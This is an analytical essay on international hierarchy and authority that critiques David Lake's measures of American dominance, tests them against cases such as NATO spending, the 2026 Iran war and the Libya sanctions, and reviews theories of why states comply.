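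The same chapter shows that most countries were under some American authority, but few had high scores. The two indices are only loosely correlated, and many countries that scored high on security scored low on economics.

### Do the indices measure authority?

Lake's security scores are too low for some countries. He takes his alliance data from the Correlates of War project, an academic database that lists formal treaties, so Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Israel count as having no alliance with the United States. He acknowledges these errors. They are serious, since the United States sent about half a million troops to the Gulf in 1990 and 1991 to defend Saudi Arabia and drive Iraq out of Kuwait. A country counted as having no alliance can get at most half of the highest possible security score for 1995, however closely it works with Washington.

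The troop indicator can also miss authority that exists in law. The Compact gives the United States full authority over Micronesia's defense, but hardly any American troops are stationed there. Panama's troop score would have fallen from the highest in the world to roughly zero when the last American bases there closed at the end of 1999. Yet under a 1977 treaty with no end date, the United States still claims a right to keep the Panama Canal open, by force if necessary.

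A more basic problem is that Lake infers acceptance from dependence. He argues that these ties are more or less discretionary, so a government that keeps them for decades without looking for other partners has tacitly accepted American influence. But Canada did look for other partners. In 1972 its government adopted the Third Option, a policy meant to make the country less vulnerable to the United States, and in 1976 it signed a cooperation agreement with the European Economic Community. The policy failed, and by 1995 the United States was taking an even larger share of Canada's exports. Much of Canada's high trade score comes from the size of the American market and the length of the border, so the score is weak evidence that Canadians thought the United States had a right to command them.

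India is a similar case. Lake's figures show significant American economic hierarchy in South Asia after 1970, although India, by far the largest country there, was non-aligned and signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union in 1971.

Lake's reliance on indirect evidence is understandable. Goodhart points out that scholars who think legitimacy is important in theory often leave it out of their empirical work because it is so hard to measure. Opinion surveys would measure it more directly, but few go back to 1950.

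We can test the security index by applying its formulas to the Soviet Union. In the 1980s East Germany had about 16 million people and some 340,000 Soviet troops, or roughly 20 per thousand people, a far higher ratio than that of American troops in Panama in 1995. Its main allies were other members of the Soviet bloc. East Germany would therefore have scored extremely high, but its communist government collapsed in 1989, so a high score is not reliable evidence of legitimacy.

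Lake could fairly answer that he designed the indicators for the modern international system and does not claim that they are valid everywhere. American troops are also better evidence of acceptance than Soviet troops were. American forces left France and the Philippines when those countries refused to keep them, so a government that lets them stay has made some kind of choice. But the formula alone can't distinguish an invited garrison from an unwanted one. Cuba's government has wanted the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay gone since the revolution of 1959, and a researcher has to know this history to leave those troops out.

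So a high score is good evidence that the United States had ways to control a country, and much weaker evidence that people there accepted its right to do so. A realist could use the same four indicators to measure American power. The scores are still useful for testing whether subordinate states behave as Lake predicts, if power alone would not produce the same behaviour.

### Treaties and arms sales

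Lake's scores exist only for the United States, so they can't show whether other hierarchies work the same way. Researchers can include other powers by studying what alliance treaties require. Wig (2011), in *The Correlates of Subordination*, used the design of military alliances from 1815 to 2003 to test a leading theory of why some security relationships are more hierarchical than others. Unlike troop numbers, treaties set out rights and duties. But governments can use them to hide a hierarchy, as the Soviet Union did in its 1955 treaty with East Germany.

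*Hierarchy and the Provision of Order in International Politics* (Beardsley, Liu and colleagues, 2020) measures hierarchy through sales of heavy weapons. A country that buys American fighter jets also needs American spare parts, missiles and training. Changing supplier means replacing much of this, which gives the seller leverage.

They first sorted states into communities that trade far more arms internally than with outsiders. Countries tend to buy weapons in bursts, so their method links each year to the years around it, and a year without deliveries does not automatically count as the end of a relationship. The method is partly random, so they ran it 100 times for each setting and counted two states as members of the same community if more than half of the runs grouped them together. In 1999, the last year of their data, the American community included Egypt and Saudi Arabia whether they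 divided the world into two, three or seven communities. The method avoids one of Lake's errors because it does not require a formal alliance.

They then calculated how unequal each community was. A state's centrality, C, is high if it supplies many other states heavily, either directly or through intermediaries. For a community of N states, the hierarchy score is the total gap between each state's centrality and the highest centrality, divided by N − 1:

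hierarchy = [(Cmax − C₁) + (Cmax − C₂) + … + (Cmax − C_N)] / (N − 1)

Suppose a community has five states. If one state sells all the weapons and has a centrality of 1, while the other four have 0, the community's hierarchy score is 4/4 = 1. If two states are equally important sellers, the score is 3/4. If all five are equally central, it is 0. In 1999 the American community was the most hierarchical in the world, while the communities that included China were flatter.

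Beardsley and colleagues used these scores to study militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. When a community was as hierarchical as any in the data, neighbouring states within it had less than half the risk of a dispute that other neighbours had. The reduction was mainly between weaker members, such as Egypt and Israel, rather than between a weaker member and its main supplier. It remained when they excluded the American community, which suggests that the United States is not the only power whose arms sales have this effect. But disputes between communities were more common when the communities were hierarchical.

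The evidence is less consistent than Beardsley and colleagues suggest. They ran the main analysis with six settings for dividing the world, and the combined effect of hierarchy and shared membership was statistically significant in four. The other two were among the settings that divided the world most finely, and in one of these two the effect was close to zero.

Beardsley and colleagues also repeated the analysis with ordinary trade. Members of the same commercial community had more disputes with one another than other states did, and hierarchy made no significant difference. They think this is because a country can usually find another buyer for its exports more easily than another supplier for its air force. If so, the trade indicator in Lake's economic index may overstate how much control the United States gets from trade.

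The score used by Beardsley and colleagues describes a whole community, so it cannot show whether Egypt is more subordinate than Israel. It also measures leverage rather than acceptance. Beardsley and colleagues broadly share Lake's view that authority rests on an exchange, but their explanation would work equally well if buyers resented the seller and obeyed only to keep their jets flying. Dependent buyers also don't obey on everything. Turkey had long bought most of its major weapons from the United States, but it bought Russian S-400 air-defense missiles despite American objections.

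### Influence capacity

The most comprehensive alternative is the Formal Bilateral Influence Capacity (FBIC) index, which covers every pair of states. Researchers at the University of Denver's Pardee Institute developed it with several partners. One of those partners, HCSS, quotes RAND researchers as calling it one of the best-developed indexes of influence (*RAND study cites Power and Influence in a Globalized World*).

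*Appendix to Interdependence and Power in a Globalized World* (Moyer, Sweijs and colleagues, 2017) describes an index that combines "bandwidth", how extensive the ties between two countries are, and "dependence", how much one relies on the other. The index measures bandwidth by trade, trade agreements, arms transfers, alliances, embassies and shared membership of international organizations. It measures dependence by trade and aid relative to the size of the economy, and by arms imports.

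Bandwidth is the same for both countries in a pair, but one usually depends more on the other. Trade of $10 billion a year between two countries is 20 percent of GDP for one with a $50 billion economy and 0.2 percent for one with a $5 trillion economy. The larger country therefore has far more capacity to influence the smaller one. When measuring bandwidth, Moyer and colleagues take the logarithm of trade, so a rise from $1 billion to $2 billion counts as much as a rise from $100 billion to $200 billion.

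The Pardee Institute (2021) used the index to compare the United States and China from 1960 to 2020, especially in Southeast Asia, and described China as challenging the American position in several regions and in more than one kind of influence. In the version of the report published as the Atlantic Council's *China-US Competition*, Ireland is the only country where the United Kingdom has more influence capacity than any other state. This is plausible as a finding about trade and other links, but it would make no sense as a measure of authority, because Ireland fought a war to leave British rule and has been a republic outside the Commonwealth since 1949.

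The Pardee Institute's *Formal Bilateral Influence Capacity* explains that its index measures the material basis for influence, not a government's willingness to use it. Moyer, Meisel and colleagues treat unequal dependence as a source of leverage, but add that whether a state can use that leverage to coerce depends on the wider situation. The index does not measure whether the weaker state thinks the stronger one has a right to command it.

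The index also leaves out covert activity, and its 2017 components do not include foreign troops. These are large gaps in a country like Syria, where analysts used the index to identify the main foreign powers after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. Russian aircraft and Iran-backed militias had kept Assad in power for years, but little of that support would show up in data on his government's embassies and trade.

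Recent data are scarce. Lake's published scores stop in 2000 and those of Beardsley and colleagues in 1999. In 2026, one page of the Pardee Institute's website said its index covered 1960 to the present, but another still listed 2020 as the final year. The University of South Florida's *Bilateral Influence Capacity Index (BICI)* describes ongoing work to check a similar measure against expert judgments and historical cases. Such checks could show whether states with high scores get their way.

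## What do subordinate states gain and give up?

A high score on Lake's indices shows that the United States had ways to control a country. To test whether that control rested on a real exchange, Lake derives four predictions about how the two sides should behave. Subordinate states should spend less on defense than other states, be more open to trade, and be more likely to join the dominant state's wars. The dominant state should come to their aid in crises more often than it helps others. A subordinate therefore gains cheaper defense, trade and protection, and fighting in the dominant state's wars is part of what it gives in return.

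He reports that all four predictions held for American hierarchy in the second half of the twentieth century. Each also has a rival explanation that doesn't involve authority.

### Lower defense spending

In his 2007 article, Lake compared countries' military spending, as a share of GDP, with their scores for security and economic hierarchy from 1950 to 2000. Countries with higher security scores spent less. Economic hierarchy was not linked to lower spending, and Lake thought he might have measured it badly or that economic subordination might not bring protection.

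*Rules and Enforcement* reruns his test with a statistical model better suited to spending figures, most of which are small while a few are very large. It allows for each country's other alliances, income per head, democracy and military strength, and for whether it was involved in a militarized dispute that year. The estimated coefficient on security hierarchy is −1.46. Because the model works in logarithms, a country with a security score of s is expected to spend this fraction of what it would spend with a score of 0:

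e^(−1.46 × s)

For a score of 1, which Panama had in 1995, the fraction is 0.23. A country that would otherwise spend 4 percent of its GDP on defense would spend about 0.9 percent. Few countries score that high, and at a more typical score of 0.2 the same country would spend about 3 percent. The estimate is imprecise, since the 95 percent confidence interval for a score of 1 runs from a cut of about 38 percent to about 91 percent.

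Security hierarchy still matters in the rerun, which controls for democracy. Democracy is a rival explanation because many American subordinates are democracies, and according to *Defense effort and institutional theories of democratic peace and victory*, democracies have lower defense burdens than other states in peacetime and keep proportionately fewer soldiers.

Free riding is harder to rule out. The economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser argued in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) that an army deterring an attack on an alliance protects every member at once, so each government has a reason to let the others pay for it.

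Suppose a large country has a GDP of $4,000 billion and its small ally has a GDP of $400 billion. If Q billion dollars a year already goes toward protecting a country, another billion is worth 200/Q billion dollars to the large country and 20/Q billion to the small one. Each country keeps spending until another billion is worth only a billion to it. On its own, the large country would spend $200 billion and the small one $20 billion, which is 5 percent of GDP for each. When they are allies, the large country's $200 billion protects both, so another billion is worth only $100 million to the small country, and it spends nothing.

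The small country has saved 5 percent of its GDP without giving anyone a right to command it. Few real allies save that much, because a country's army also does things that matter only to that country. But Olson and Zeckhauser found that the larger members of NATO paid a disproportionate share of its costs in 1964.

One way to separate the two explanations is to look at countries near American troops that don't host any themselves. If free riding explains low spending, these neighbours should spend less too, since they benefit from the protection without conceding anything.

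Allen, Flynn and VanDusky-Allen (2015), in *Regions of Hierarchy and Security*, examined American deployments from 1950 to 2005 and found the opposite. Countries that hosted few or no American troops spent more on defence when there were more American troops in the region. Most host countries spent less, but only if their neighbours also hosted troops. This seems to support Lake, since the savings went to countries inside the hierarchy, but it isn't conclusive. The United States often sends troops to dangerous regions, where every country has reason to arm, and a hostile government such as Iran's may arm because of the troops nearby.

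Evidence from NATO conflicts with Lake's prediction. In earlier work, Allen and colleagues found that NATO members spend more on defense when the United States stations more troops on their territory. They think these countries are strong enough to produce security jointly with the United States instead of giving up autonomy in exchange for it. Kinne and Kang similarly report, in a study of burden sharing, that bilateral defense cooperation agreements raise military spending.

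Nearly every country in Western Europe gets the top alliance score on Lake's index, and he credits American hierarchy with the region's peace. If the region is hierarchical enough for that explanation to hold, it also counts against the prediction about spending. Lake could answer that NATO is one of the less hierarchical American relationships, as he has argued elsewhere, but that would weaken his explanation of the peace.

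### More trade

Lake finds that subordinate states are more open to trade, especially with other subordinates of the same dominant state. Relying on trade is risky because a country that imports most of its fuel or grain is in trouble if the supplier cuts it off. When both countries are subordinate to the same state, that state reduces the risk by protecting them and helping to settle their disputes. Trade between them is also cheaper because they both follow the dominant state's rules.

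The result for the economic index may partly follow from how the index and openness are defined. Openness usually means a country's total trade divided by its GDP, and half of the economic index is based on trade with the United States divided by GDP. If Honduras sells more bananas to Americans and nothing else changes, both measures rise.

The security index avoids this overlap, but it divides American troops by the host's population, so the same garrison gives a small country a higher score. Small countries also tend to trade more of what they produce, because their home markets are too small to supply everything they need.

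Comparing pairs of countries is more informative, and *Data*, the page of files for Lake's 2009 book, lists a separate dataset of pairs. The main rival explanation is distance, because trade between two countries generally rises with the size of their economies and falls with the distance between them. Guatemala and Honduras are both American subordinates, but they also share a border and a language, and they would probably trade a good deal even if the United States had never been involved with them. A fair comparison would use pairs with economies of similar size and a similar distance between them, but no common protector.

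The dominant state can also demand openness. Lake notes that after the Second World War, the United States insisted that its new subordinates in Europe give up the trade preferences they had kept within their empires. A British minister who valued those preferences would have considered this a loss.

### Help in a crisis

The bargain depends most on whether the protector helps its subordinates in a crisis. Lake finds that the United States is significantly more likely to join a crisis on the side of a subordinate than to help other states, and that its help becomes more likely as the level of hierarchy rises. He tested this on separate databases of militarized disputes and international crises, so the result doesn't depend on a single definition of a crisis.

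He doesn't expect the United States to help every time. But if it had abandoned its subordinates about as often as it ignored other states, the prediction would have failed, and the exchange would have been a poor description of these relationships.

A realist can accept the result but explain it differently. The security index is based on alliances and troops, and an American president has reason to respond when someone attacks a treaty ally or shoots at American troops, whether or not the host country accepts American authority. The finding therefore supports Lake's claim that the United States provides protection, but it offers little evidence about what the protected countries give in return.

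The prediction also doesn't cover conflicts between two subordinates. In 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain. Both were American allies, Argentina through the Rio Pact, the defense treaty of the Americas, and Britain through NATO. The United States first tried to mediate and then supplied Britain with missiles and intelligence. Lake's theory explains why the United States would help a subordinate, but not why it chose Britain.

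### Following the leader into war

When a subordinate state joins its dominant state's wars, it gives the clearest evidence of authority, because joining requires some sacrifice. Lake finds that subordinates are more likely to join once their dominant state is fighting. He regards their participation as a largely symbolic way of acknowledging its authority, though declaring war always carries some burden.

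The evidence from the Vietnam War is more mixed. South Korea, which hosted a large American garrison, had about 50,000 soldiers in Vietnam at the height of the war. But the United States paid many of the costs and promised to modernize South Korea's army, so the South Korean government also had good commercial and military reasons to take part. Britain and Canada, both NATO members, sent no combat troops, although President Johnson very much wanted British ones.

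Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Governments that host American bases usually share an enemy with the United States, and that enemy may explain both the bases and the decision to fight. In that case, the troops are in the country because the two governments already cooperate.

Shared values could have the same effect. In *Shared Norms, Hierarchical Maintenance, and International Hierarchy*, Kurz (2013) found that American hierarchies from 1950 to 2010 were associated with shared norms, which he defines to include forms of government, economic systems and religion. Two capitalist democracies may host each other's troops and fight the same wars because they want similar things.

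Kurz also examined whether the United States could maintain its hierarchies with rewards and punishments such as foreign aid, economic sanctions and military intervention. These were seldom associated with greater compliance. This seems to count against the realist view that weaker states obey because strong ones can bribe or hurt them. It also fits poorly with Lake's theory, in which punishment helps to keep subordinates in line. But the United States has more reason to punish countries that are already defying it, which could hide any effect the punishment has.

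### Hierarchy or neighbourhood?

All four findings share a weakness. Lake reports in a footnote that the estimates for security and economic hierarchy typically become statistically insignificant when he controls for region. With these controls, the analysis compares countries within the same region, such as Honduras with Guatemala instead of Pakistan.

Lake thinks the results are sound and that the effects of hierarchy and region are hard to separate because countries in the same region tend to have similar scores. He is right that an insignificant result doesn't show that hierarchy has no effect, since countries like Honduras and Guatemala differ too little for us to estimate one. But this also means that the original results can't rule out that other things neighbours have in common explain them. Central American countries, with weak neighbours and an ocean on either side, might have spent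 little on defense even without American protection.

Following one country over time avoids part of this problem. Panama abolished its army after the American invasion of 1989, and the last American bases there closed ten years later. If American troops had been the reason Panama needed no army, it should have considered building one when they left, but it never did. Lake could point out that the United States still claims the right to defend the canal. But it is at least as plausible that Panama needed no army because nobody was threatening to invade it.

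Lake also compares whole regions, using a classification by Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, two scholars of regional security. In a conflict formation, states fear war and expect others to use force. In a security regime, they still fear war, but rules restrain them. In a security community, they no longer expect to fight each other.

| Region | American hierarchy, 1950–2000 | Regional order around 2000 |
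|---|---|---|
| North America | High | Security community |
| Western Europe | High in security, but economic hierarchy gone by the early 1970s | Security community |
| South America | High in security | Security regime |
| Former Soviet Union | Almost none in security, though Russia dominates | Security regime |
| East Asia | High early in the Cold War, then much lower in security | Conflict formation, with a security regime emerging in Southeast Asia |
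| South Asia | Almost none in security | Conflict formation |
| Middle East | Almost none in security, except in the 1950s and after 1990 | Conflict formation |
| Southern Africa | Almost none in security | Conflict formation |

Lake describes this pattern only as a correlation. He contrasts Argentina and Brazil, which developed rules for managing their rivalry while under American hierarchy, with India and Pakistan, which did not. But India and Pakistan have a disputed border in Kashmir and a history of mass killing at partition. Pakistan joined two American-backed alliances in the 1950s and still fought India in 1965. The United States may have found it easier to build hierarchy where neighbours had less to fight about.

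Lake admits one exception, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Its members began to build a security regime almost entirely outside American hierarchy, and it grew stronger after American forces left Vietnam. The regime stalled in the late 1990s, after a financial crisis and the violence in East Timor. Lake may concede too much, because two of ASEAN's five founders, Thailand and the Philippines, were allies of the United States and hosted its bases.

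Elsewhere he overstates the support for his theory. He counts the former Soviet Union as evidence because Russia kept order there, but he has no scores for Russian hierarchy. Russia also invaded Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014 and 2022, so a dominant state can prevent wars between its neighbours and still invade them.

*Rules and Enforcement* provides some evidence from individual countries. It finds that those with higher American security scores were less likely to start militarized disputes between 1950 and 2000. The predicted chance in a given year falls from as much as 8 percent at the bottom of the index to below 1 percent for scores between 2 and 3. Very few countries ever had scores that high, which are two to three times Panama's in 1995. At a score of 1, the same coefficient implies a chance of roughly 3 percent. Economic hierarchy again had no reliable effect. Beardsley and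 colleagues' finding about arms suppliers is consistent with the security result, but the analysis in *Rules and Enforcement* has no regional controls, so Lake's footnote applies to it too.

Hierarchy doesn't prevent every war, even where it is strongest. In 1969 El Salvador invaded Honduras, although both were subordinates of the United States, and several thousand people died. The Organization of American States arranged a ceasefire within days and pressed El Salvador to withdraw, which fits Lake's narrower claim that disputes between subordinates are easier to contain.

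### NATO's 5 percent pledge

In June 2025 NATO's members agreed to raise defense spending to 5 percent of GDP by 2035. They would spend at least 3.5 percent on core defense, such as soldiers and weapons, and up to 1.5 percent on related projects, such as bridges that can carry tanks. Donald Trump had been demanding 5 percent since January. Pedro Sánchez, Spain's prime minister, accepted the summit declaration but said Spain could meet its obligations with 2.1 percent.

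Lake's theory can explain the pledge either as subordinates obeying a command or as subordinates losing faith in American protection and preparing to defend themselves. If they had refused to spend more, the theory could have explained that as the usual benefit of subordination. Because it fits either outcome, the pledge doesn't support it.

Fear of Russia explains the timing and pattern of the increases better than either obedience or disobedience to Washington. European members and Canada raised their combined defense spending from about 1.4 percent of GDP in 2014, the year Russia seized Crimea, to about 2 percent in 2024, before Trump asked for 5 percent. By NATO's estimates for 2025, only Poland, Lithuania and Latvia spent more than 3.5 percent, and all three border Russia. Spain is among the European members farthest from Russia.

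Poland is also a difficult case for Lake's first prediction. It hosts thousands of American troops, yet it spends a larger share of its GDP on defense than the United States does. Free riding explains Spain better than Poland, but it can also explain some of the increase elsewhere, since a small ally should spend more if it expects the large one to do less. To see whether American authority made a difference, we would need to look at countries far from Russia. If Portugal were spending 3.5 percent of GDP on core defense by 2035, fear of invasion would be an unlikely reason, but fear of American tariffs might be a plausible one.

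### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel's attack on Iran on 28 February 2026 was a clearer test of Lake's fourth prediction, that subordinates follow their leader into war. If the prediction is right, the countries with the most American troops and the closest alliances should have been the readiest to join.

Israel fought Iran beside the United States from the first day. But it hosts few American troops, and Lake's alliance data list no alliance between the two countries, so its security score on his index would be close to zero. Israel also had its own reasons to fight Iran, so its participation is poor evidence of deference.

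Countries that would score much higher were more reluctant. Britain refused to let the United States use its bases for the first strikes, then allowed their use for what it called defensive strikes on Iranian missile sites. Spain refused to let the United States use the bases at Rota and Morón, and Trump threatened to cut off trade with Spain. Germany declined when Trump asked allies in March for warships to help reopen the Strait of Hormuz.

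The Gulf states had even less choice about their involvement. In January, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had said they would not let their airspace be used to attack Iran. Iran fired missiles and drones at both anyway, and at other Gulf countries that host American forces. Unlike in Saudi Arabia's case in 1991, a host could now become a target even after trying to stay out.

One war can't refute a prediction about averages, but to defend the prediction, Lake would have to show that American subordinates were still more likely to help than comparable countries outside the hierarchy. Lending a base is a poor measure of help because countries without American bases have none to lend.

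Lake could also say that joining this war lay outside American authority. The 1988 agreement between the United States and Spain supports him, since it requires Spanish permission for uses of the bases beyond its agreed purposes. Spain therefore refused something the United States had no right to command, and Trump's trade threat was coercion. This is a good defense of the idea that authority covers only some of a subordinate's actions. But it weakens the fourth prediction, because if a state has no duty to join a war, it doesn't reject anyone's authority by staying out or necessarily acknowledge it by joining.

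## Why do states comply with authority they could resist?

Spain's refusal to let the United States use its bases against Iran is easier to explain than the many cases in which a government could have refused a stronger state but complied. In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999), the political scientist Ian Hurd gave three reasons why anyone obeys a rule: they fear punishment, they gain by obeying, or they believe the rule ought to be obeyed. Scholars of domestic politics routinely use all three. Hurd complained that international relations scholars had developed the first two and mostly neglected the third, without explaining why states should have fewer motives than citizens.

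### Fear, interest and duty

A government that obeys out of fear cares about a rule only as a guide to what will be punished. Suppose it would gain 10 by breaking the rule and lose 40 if punished. If it is indifferent to risk, it will obey only when it expects the ruler to punish more than a quarter of violations. The ruler therefore has to spend resources on surveillance as well as punishment. Hurd adds that coercion breeds resentment, so each use of it makes the subordinate less willing to comply without it. Fear is also a poor way to get people to do a job well. Troops who can seize a customs house can't easily make an allied intelligence service share its best information.

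A ruler can appeal to a subordinate's self-interest by making obedience its best option. Hurd, like Krasner, distinguishes this from coercion by whether the weaker side ends up worse off than before, but the distinction is less clear when the ruler has used force to remove the subordinate's alternatives. A ruler that relies on self-interest also has to keep providing benefits, and the subordinate will leave when it sees something better. The Philippine Senate voted against keeping the American bases despite years of rising aid.

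A government that believes it ought to obey has made an outside standard part of how it sees its own interests, which Hurd calls internalization. It obeys by habit and has to think only when it might disobey. If the government in the example disliked breaking the rule enough to count it as a loss of 6, the ruler would need to punish only a little over one violation in ten. Hurd would probably object to this arithmetic, because a government that has fully internalized a rule doesn't weigh up breaking it, but either way the ruler needs much less enforcement.

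Such beliefs take a lot of resources to create, though, and they restrict the ruler too. If it breaks the rules it has taught others, it looks like a hypocrite, and its opponents can cite those rules against it. A government that believes in a rule can even disobey a command because it thinks the command violates that rule.

In practice, states comply from a mix of motives that changes over time. Hurd thinks most institutions, perhaps including every modern liberal democracy, begin in coercion or self-interest and may acquire legitimacy later. He denies that this makes legitimacy a disguised form of coercion, because a government that people now obey willingly, even if it once ruled by force, works differently from one that still has to force them.

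### Belief and moral judgement

Most of this literature starts from the work of the German sociologist Max Weber. He observed that rulers rarely settle for obedience based on fear or gain, and also try to make people believe in their right to rule. He sorted these beliefs by whether they rested on tradition, a leader's extraordinary personal qualities, or the legality of an office, without considering whether the ruler deserved them.

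In *The Strategic Use of Liberal Internationalism*, Hurd (2005) treats legitimacy as a matter of what states believe. He contrasts this approach with that of the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who judges by an outside standard whether a belief in legitimacy is well founded. Deciding whether states should obey the UN Security Council requires an approach like Buchanan's, but knowing what states believe is more useful for predicting whether they will obey.

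The British political theorist David Beetham objected to Weber's treatment of legitimacy as only a belief, because rulers could then manufacture it with propaganda. In *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), Beetham argued that power is legitimate when it follows established rules, beliefs shared by rulers and subordinates can justify those rules, and subordinates show their consent through their actions.

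The American landing in the Dominican Republic in 1965 does badly on Beetham's first condition, conformity to rules. It does better on the second, justification by shared beliefs, among governments that feared communism, and the vote for a peace force is some evidence of the third, consent. The conditions suit the study of states because rules, justifications and votes leave records, which private beliefs often don't.

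### Where the belief comes from

Researchers have mostly looked for the sources of legitimacy in what an institution delivers and how it makes decisions. Minatti (2024), in *Legitimate governance in international politics*, reviews this work and objects that nobody can list the sources in advance, because audiences want different things. When NATO tried to build a government in Afghanistan, it expected public services to win support. But many rural Afghans had never looked to the state for services, which came mostly from local authorities, and they judged NATO's actions partly by the fact that NATO was foreign. The first Trump administration attacked the World Trade Organization because it objected to the idea of multilateral trade, so fairer procedures would not have satisfied it.

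The objection is right, but it creates a risk of circular reasoning. If a researcher infers what people wanted only from whom they accepted, those wants can't explain the acceptance. The researcher must first establish what the people wanted, perhaps from what they demanded of earlier rulers.

Benefits are the source closest to the exchange Lake describes, and the hardest to separate from self-interest. A fair procedure is easier to separate because it can persuade even the losing state to comply. A government that loses a border case before a court it respects may give up the land even though it thinks the judges were wrong. With shared values, a government may accept a leader because it already wants the kind of order the leader defends.

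A dominant state can also change what other governments want. Ikenberry and Kupchan (1990), in *Socialization and hegemonic power*, argued that leading states exercise power partly by changing the beliefs of elites in weaker states, who come to embrace the leader's ideals. They expected this to happen mainly after wars and political crises, when old elites have lost credibility and new ones need ideas to govern by. They also thought coercion and material rewards usually come before the change in beliefs. Japan after 1945 fits this account well. American occupiers drafted its constitution in 1946, including the article renouncing war, and Japanese politicians later defended that article against American requests for rearmament.

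Elites may also defer to someone who knows more than they do. Michael Zürn, a German scholar of global governance, calls this reflexive authority. Subordinates know their own knowledge is limited, so they take the authority's requests and assessments seriously without checking each one. They still monitor its record and can stop deferring. For example, the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, ranks school systems by its PISA tests but can't order changes. Germany still began major school reforms after its poor results in 2001.

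Zürn's kind of authority is easy to damage. In early 2022 American intelligence agencies warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine, and several European governments doubted them, partly because the same agencies had been wrong about Iraqi weapons in 2003. Calling this kind of influence authority also stretches the concept, since nobody has a duty to obey a ranking. *The Turn to Authority beyond States* (Peters and Karlsson Schaffer 2013) notes that stricter definitions would exclude such cases, while including them may make the concept too broad to be useful.

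*Four Conceptions of Authority in International Relations* (Jorg Kustermans and Rikkert Horemans, 2022) sorts the field's ideas of authority into contract, domination, impression and consecration. Authority as contract is the kind Lake describes. Under domination, people accept a ruler because unequal power has come to seem normal. Impression depends on a ruler whose qualities or achievements inspire deference, and consecration depends on ceremony that connects the ruler with something the community holds sacred.

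The relationship between Korea's kings and the emperors of Ming China could illustrate all four. The Korean court gained a protector, which sent armies against a Japanese invasion in the 1590s. It also had little hope of defeating China, and its scholars admired Chinese learning. A new king received a patent of investiture from the emperor, whose own claim to rule rested on the mandate of heaven. Under Hurd's three motives, the protection would count as interest and the threat as fear, but the admiration and the ceremony would both count as belief. The typology is more helpful because it separates these two, and a defeat in war could end the admiration but leave the ceremony in place. After the Manchus overthrew the Ming in 1644, Koreans built a shrine to Ming emperors who could no longer protect or punish them.

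### Between interest and duty

Lake defines authority by duty, but he derives it from an exchange that both sides enter for their own benefit. Peters and Karlsson Schaffer describe the resulting dilemma. If a theory strictly separates authority from force and self-interest, hardly any relations between states may qualify. If it allows authority to arise from self-interested consent backed by force, it can't easily distinguish authority from relations that nobody considers rightful.

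Some sociologists take a strict view of authority. Peter Blau, whom Hurd quotes, thought that a person who has to offer rewards or make threats shows that he lacks authority. By this standard, American grants to Micronesia are evidence against American authority there, but for Lake the grants could help make that authority acceptable.

Lake's answer to the dilemma is, roughly, that interest and duty apply to different decisions. People accept a ruler because they want order, and would withdraw their acceptance if the order failed. But once they have accepted the ruler, they have a duty to obey particular commands, including some that leave them worse off. A taxpayer may support the tax system because she wants roads and hospitals, and still feel obliged to pay this year's bill in full when she could get away with paying less. Lake adds that people invest in an existing order. An exporter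 who has borrowed money to build a factory for the American market has a stake in American authority and will put pressure on politicians who defy it.

The first part of this answer is convincing, since people often keep promises that they made for selfish reasons. The second part still depends on self-interest, because the exporter supports the order for the sake of the factory. Lake's theory therefore differs from a theory of self-interest mainly in its predictions about commands that don't benefit subordinates. If subordinates obey only the commands that benefit them, duty adds nothing to the explanation.

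### Telling the motives apart

High rates of compliance can't settle the matter, because all three motives produce them. Hurd also rejects the habit of assuming fear or self-interest until somebody proves otherwise, since those motives are just as hard to prove. Four kinds of evidence can help:

| | Fear | Self-interest | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| When nobody is watching | Breaks the rule | Obeys if the rule itself pays | Usually obeys |
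| When obeying is costly | Obeys if the penalty costs more | Disobeys unless it gains elsewhere | Often obeys, up to a point |
| When it breaks the rule | Hides the violation | Gives whatever excuse is useful | Apologizes, or argues that the rule didn't apply |
| When the ruler punishes another state | Tries to avoid being next | Helps if helping pays | Supports punishment it considers deserved |

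Hurd thinks it is inconsistent to speak of a state obeying a legitimate rule against its interests, because believing the rule is legitimate has already changed what the state sees as its interests. The test in the second row still makes sense if it uses the interests the state had before the command. In 1994 the Security Council was considering sanctions on North Korea over its nuclear program. The sanctions would have stopped Koreans in Japan from sending money home, which was worth between $600 million and $1.8 billion a year to a North Korean economy of about $20 billion. Japan lobbied against strong sanctions but announced beforehand that it would obey whatever the Council decided.

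Japan's promise to obey the Security Council's sanctions looks like duty. Hurd acknowledges that Japan may instead have wanted to improve its chances of a permanent seat on the Council, but he points out that obedience would help only if other states thought it was right. The Council never imposed the sanctions, so Japan didn't have to keep its promise.

Hurd's main evidence in 1999 came from state borders, and he argued by elimination. Many borders are undefended, and others are indefensible. Canada, for example, could not stop an American invasion. Yet by his count, South Vietnam was the only state that conquest had eliminated against its will since 1945. He concluded that fear can't explain why conquest is so rare. He also ruled out self-interest, because foreign ministries don't constantly calculate whether to invade their neighbours.

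Habitual compliance shows that a government isn't recalculating whether to comply, but not that it feels a duty to. Someone who never considers robbing the corner shop may be honest, or may have concluded long ago that it isn't worth it and stopped thinking about it.

### The sanctions on Libya

A bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie in December 1988 and killed 270 people. American and British investigators blamed two Libyan agents. In 1992, after Libya refused to hand them over, the Security Council banned arms sales to Libya and flights to and from it. In 1993 it added a freeze on some Libyan assets and a ban on certain oil technology. Every UN member had a legal duty to apply these sanctions, but the Council had no police to enforce that duty. Although the Council is not a dominant state, the United States and Britain were using its authority to get other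 governments to do what they wanted.

Most governments, even Iran, complied with the sanctions on Libya for the first few years. Hurd attributes this partly to the Security Council having followed proper procedure, but also to American and British pressure and to how little governments had to give up. The sanctions left out Libya's oil, which made up about 85 percent of the value of its exports in 1991, because several European countries depended on it. Italy bought about a quarter of its imported oil from Libya. So we can't tell from the early record whether governments would have obeyed a command that did them serious harm.

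The violations are more informative. Foreign companies smuggled goods into Libya secretly, with Libyan help, as the table predicts for actors who fear punishment, but governments that broke the flight ban did so openly. In June 1998 the Organization of African Unity (OAU) declared that its members could ignore the ban from September. That month, planes from Sudan, Chad, Niger, Mali, the Central African Republic and the Gambia flew to Tripoli.

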